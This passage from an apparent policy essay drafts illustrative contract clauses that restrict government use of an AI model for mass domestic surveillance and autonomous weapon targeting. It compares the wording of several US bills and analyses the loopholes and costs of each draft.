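> (b) pay, health care and other routine administration for the Customer's own staff;
> (c) defense of the Customer's own computer networks;
> (d) finding people whom a natural disaster endangers so that rescuers can reach them, if the Customer deletes the results within 30 days;
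> (e) searches during the first 72 hours after a senior official states in writing that delay would probably cost lives. The official may do this once per event and shall explain the decision to the Panel afterwards.
>
> **6. Examples.** The Customer breaks this clause if it buys a city's phone-location records and asks the Model, even once, who attended a meeting. It does not break this clause if it asks the Model to translate foreign newspapers that mention Americans. These examples do not narrow the other paragraphs.
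>
> **7. Purpose.** This clause exists to prevent the use of the Model to examine the lives of large numbers of people without a court's approval for each one. The Panel shall disregard any arrangement that has no substantial practical effect except to avoid the limit. The Customer may not rely on this paragraph to justify a use that the other paragraphs forbid.
>
> **8. Priority.** This clause prevails over every other term, including any permission for lawful uses, any description of the work and any limit on refusals. It forbids lawful uses as well as unlawful ones, and later changes in law or policy do not loosen it. Its words have the meaning an ordinary reader would give them. Neither party is the sole drafter.
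>
> **9. Decisions.** The three cleared experts named in Annex A (the "Panel") decide what this clause means and whether the Customer has broken it. The Customer shall log how many people each use covers and give the Panel the logs on request. If the Customer does not provide the logs within ten days of a request, the Panel shall presume a breach. When either party refers a use to the Panel, the Customer shall stop that use until the Panel answers, except under paragraph 5(e). The Panel shall answer within five working days. If the Panel finds a breach, the Provider may suspend service or withhold new versions of the Model without owing damages.

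### Redrafting the weapons clause

The vendor's other starting sentence is "The model may not be used in fully autonomous weapons." The customer could easily evade this by arguing that a weapon isn't "fully" autonomous, so the vendor should delete that word and make the prohibition depend on whether a person chose the target. *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, explains that her bill takes its definitions from the Pentagon's directive. The bill therefore covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets on their own. Schiff's bill covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets. The "or" helps because it also covers a weapon that selects targets and leaves the firing to something else.

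The customer could next argue that a model in a data center or at headquarters is not "in" the weapon. The restriction should therefore cover any attack that relies on the model's output, wherever the model runs. The House defense bill's markup has useful wording. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it concerns systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, though it only requires the Pentagon to write guidelines for them. Schiff's bill, by contrast, exempts systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets.

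### What counts as a human decision

If the draft requires a human decision, an officer could comply by approving 200 targets with one click. Slotkin's bill requires "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision," which leaves the department to decide whether one click is enough. The Coons-Reed bill defines two levels of human judgment, but the definitions describe how dangerous a weapon would be if it failed and don't specify what a person has to do.

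A bipartisan House bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or," oversight alone would be enough. The bill's better provision would, for five years, require commanders to verify each AI-generated target with a non-AI source.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a minimum review time, the "five-second rule" described in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. The rule is meant to stop operators from becoming rubber stamps. A minimum time is easy to check, but one operator could still approve 720 targets an hour, and the 20-second reviews reported in Gaza would pass. Requiring the operator to look at independent evidence for each target seems more useful than a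 short delay.

### An exception for missile defense

The draft needs an exception for missile defense, because an officer shouldn't have to review evidence while a missile approaches. Such an exception is easy to word badly. Gillibrand's bill exempts "interception of surface-to-air missiles," which are fired from the ground at aircraft, so read literally, the exception does not cover a ballistic missile heading for a city. A separate exception for local defense covers missiles aimed at crewed bases, ships and vehicles. The drafters may have meant interception *by* surface-to-air missiles.

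Schiff's exception applies when a person has no time to authorize each shot and when death or serious injury is not foreseeable. It lists systems used only to defend against incoming munitions and then, on a separate line, "unmanned aircraft systems." The drafters probably meant defense against drones, but the layout lets a lawyer argue that the exception covers drones themselves, including ones that attack empty vehicles.

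The vendor can avoid both problems by describing what the system may shoot at. The following clause is also an illustration, not legal advice.

> **1. Rule.** If the Model helped to find, choose or rank a Target, or controls any part of the attack, the Customer shall not attack that Target until a person decides to attack it. This applies wherever the Model runs.
>
> **2. Decision.** A person decides only if that person:
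> (a) considers one Target at a time;
> (b) examines evidence about the Target that no AI system produced;
> (c) has the authority and enough time to refuse;
> (d) records their name and reasons before the attack, and sets a time within the next 24 hours when the decision expires.
>
> **3. Target.** A "Target" is one person, vehicle, vessel, aircraft or building, or one group of them that is together in one place and visible in the evidence. A type or class of target is not a Target.
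>
> **4. Lost contact.** A weapon that loses contact with its operator shall not attack anything that a person has not already decided to attack under paragraph 2.
>
> **5. Defense.** Paragraphs 1 to 4 do not apply to the interception of missiles, rockets, shells or uncrewed aircraft already heading toward people or property that the Customer is defending. An officer shall first set the area and hours of operation, and an operator shall be able to stop the system.
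>
> **6. Testing.** If a weapon uses the Model, the Customer shall test that weapon as DoD Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023, required on that date, or as any later version requires where that version is stricter.
>
> **7. Other terms.** Paragraphs 8 and 9 of the surveillance clause also apply to this clause, except that the Customer need log only its decisions under paragraph 2.

### What still gets through

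The surveillance clause allows the agency to profile 900 journalists every month because it targets only *mass* surveillance. A vendor that also fears the persecution of small groups needs a separate restriction with no threshold, perhaps one on selecting people for their political or religious activity. Schiff's and Slotkin's bills both contain such a ban, but Schiff's applies to profiling based "solely" on the exercise of rights and Slotkin's to AI used "solely" to profile protected activities. An agency could evade either ban by adding another reason.

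The customer could also use another company's model to process the location records, then ask the vendor's model to write a memo about the results. Under paragraph 3, everyone in the records should count, because another tool searched those records to prepare the input. But the lawyer would argue that writing a memo does not identify or rank anyone, and might succeed. Even if that argument fails, the customer can have the other model write the memo too, and no vendor's contract can restrict what a customer does entirely with someone else's model.

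The emergency exception is probably the weakest part of the text. An official could treat each new protest as a separate "event" and predict that delay would lead to deaths, much as the Justice Department interpreted "imminent" to cover threats with no known date. The panel would see the explanations and could object to a pattern, but only after the first few searches had happened.

Under the weapons clause, a tired officer can look at a drone image for two seconds, type "hostile vehicle" and approve the strike. The officer would have complied with most of paragraph 2, and compliance with the rest depends on whether two seconds was "enough time." A lawyer could also stretch "group" to cover everyone in a crowded market, since they are together in one place and visible. The law of war would still forbid attacking civilians there, but the crowd would count as a single Target under the contract.

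Both clauses also depend on records the customer keeps. If an agency on a closed network leaves a search out of its log and no employee reports it, the panel will not find the search.

### Legitimate work the drafts would block

After a bombing, investigators might want to know which of 20,000 phones near the scene had also been near an earlier attack. Paragraph 5(e) would allow the search for 72 hours if delay could cost lives, but many investigations take months. The court-order exception would not help, because the investigators cannot name the phones' owners until they have done the search. The vendor could accept an order that specifies a small area and a short period, but this would give the customer's lawyer new words to interpret.

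The surveillance clause would also block a study of how an epidemic spreads between cities if the model had to follow individual phones. It would stop a fraud team from using the model to score thousands of contractors' employees. The presumption that an unidentified person lives in the United States would slow down foreign intelligence work on anonymous accounts.

The weapons clause would stop a crew from using a model to defend automatically against a massed attack by crewed speedboats or aircraft, because the defensive exception covers only threats with nobody aboard. It would also rule out a drone that searches an area for enemy radar and attacks what it finds after losing contact. Some of these weapons might eventually make fewer mistakes than people. Slotkin's bill allows a waiver for extraordinary national-security circumstances if the weapon's error rate is no higher than that of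 trained operators doing the same job. The Coons-Reed bill exempts certain unmonitored weapons from its review rules if the secretary finds them safer than monitored ones and no defense committee objects within 30 days. A vendor could add a similar exception and have the panel check the test results.

### Why a customer might refuse

An agency could reasonably object to giving outsiders a log of its searches, even one with only numbers, because a sudden increase could reveal an operation. It could also argue that it should not be presumed in breach for withholding records it has a legal duty to protect. The Pentagon would repeat its objection to Anthropic's restrictions, and it has suppliers with looser terms. Axios reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

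The length of the surveillance clause is another drawback. Its nine paragraphs contain many new words for lawyers to dispute, and an analyst is unlikely to remember them all. If the customer will accept only a short restriction, most of the protection against bulk analysis of purchased records can fit in two sentences:

> In any 30-day period, the Customer and its contractors shall not use the Model or its output to search or analyze location, communications or purchase records of more than 1,000 people in the United States, however they obtained the records. This limit applies even if the law or another term of this agreement permits the use.
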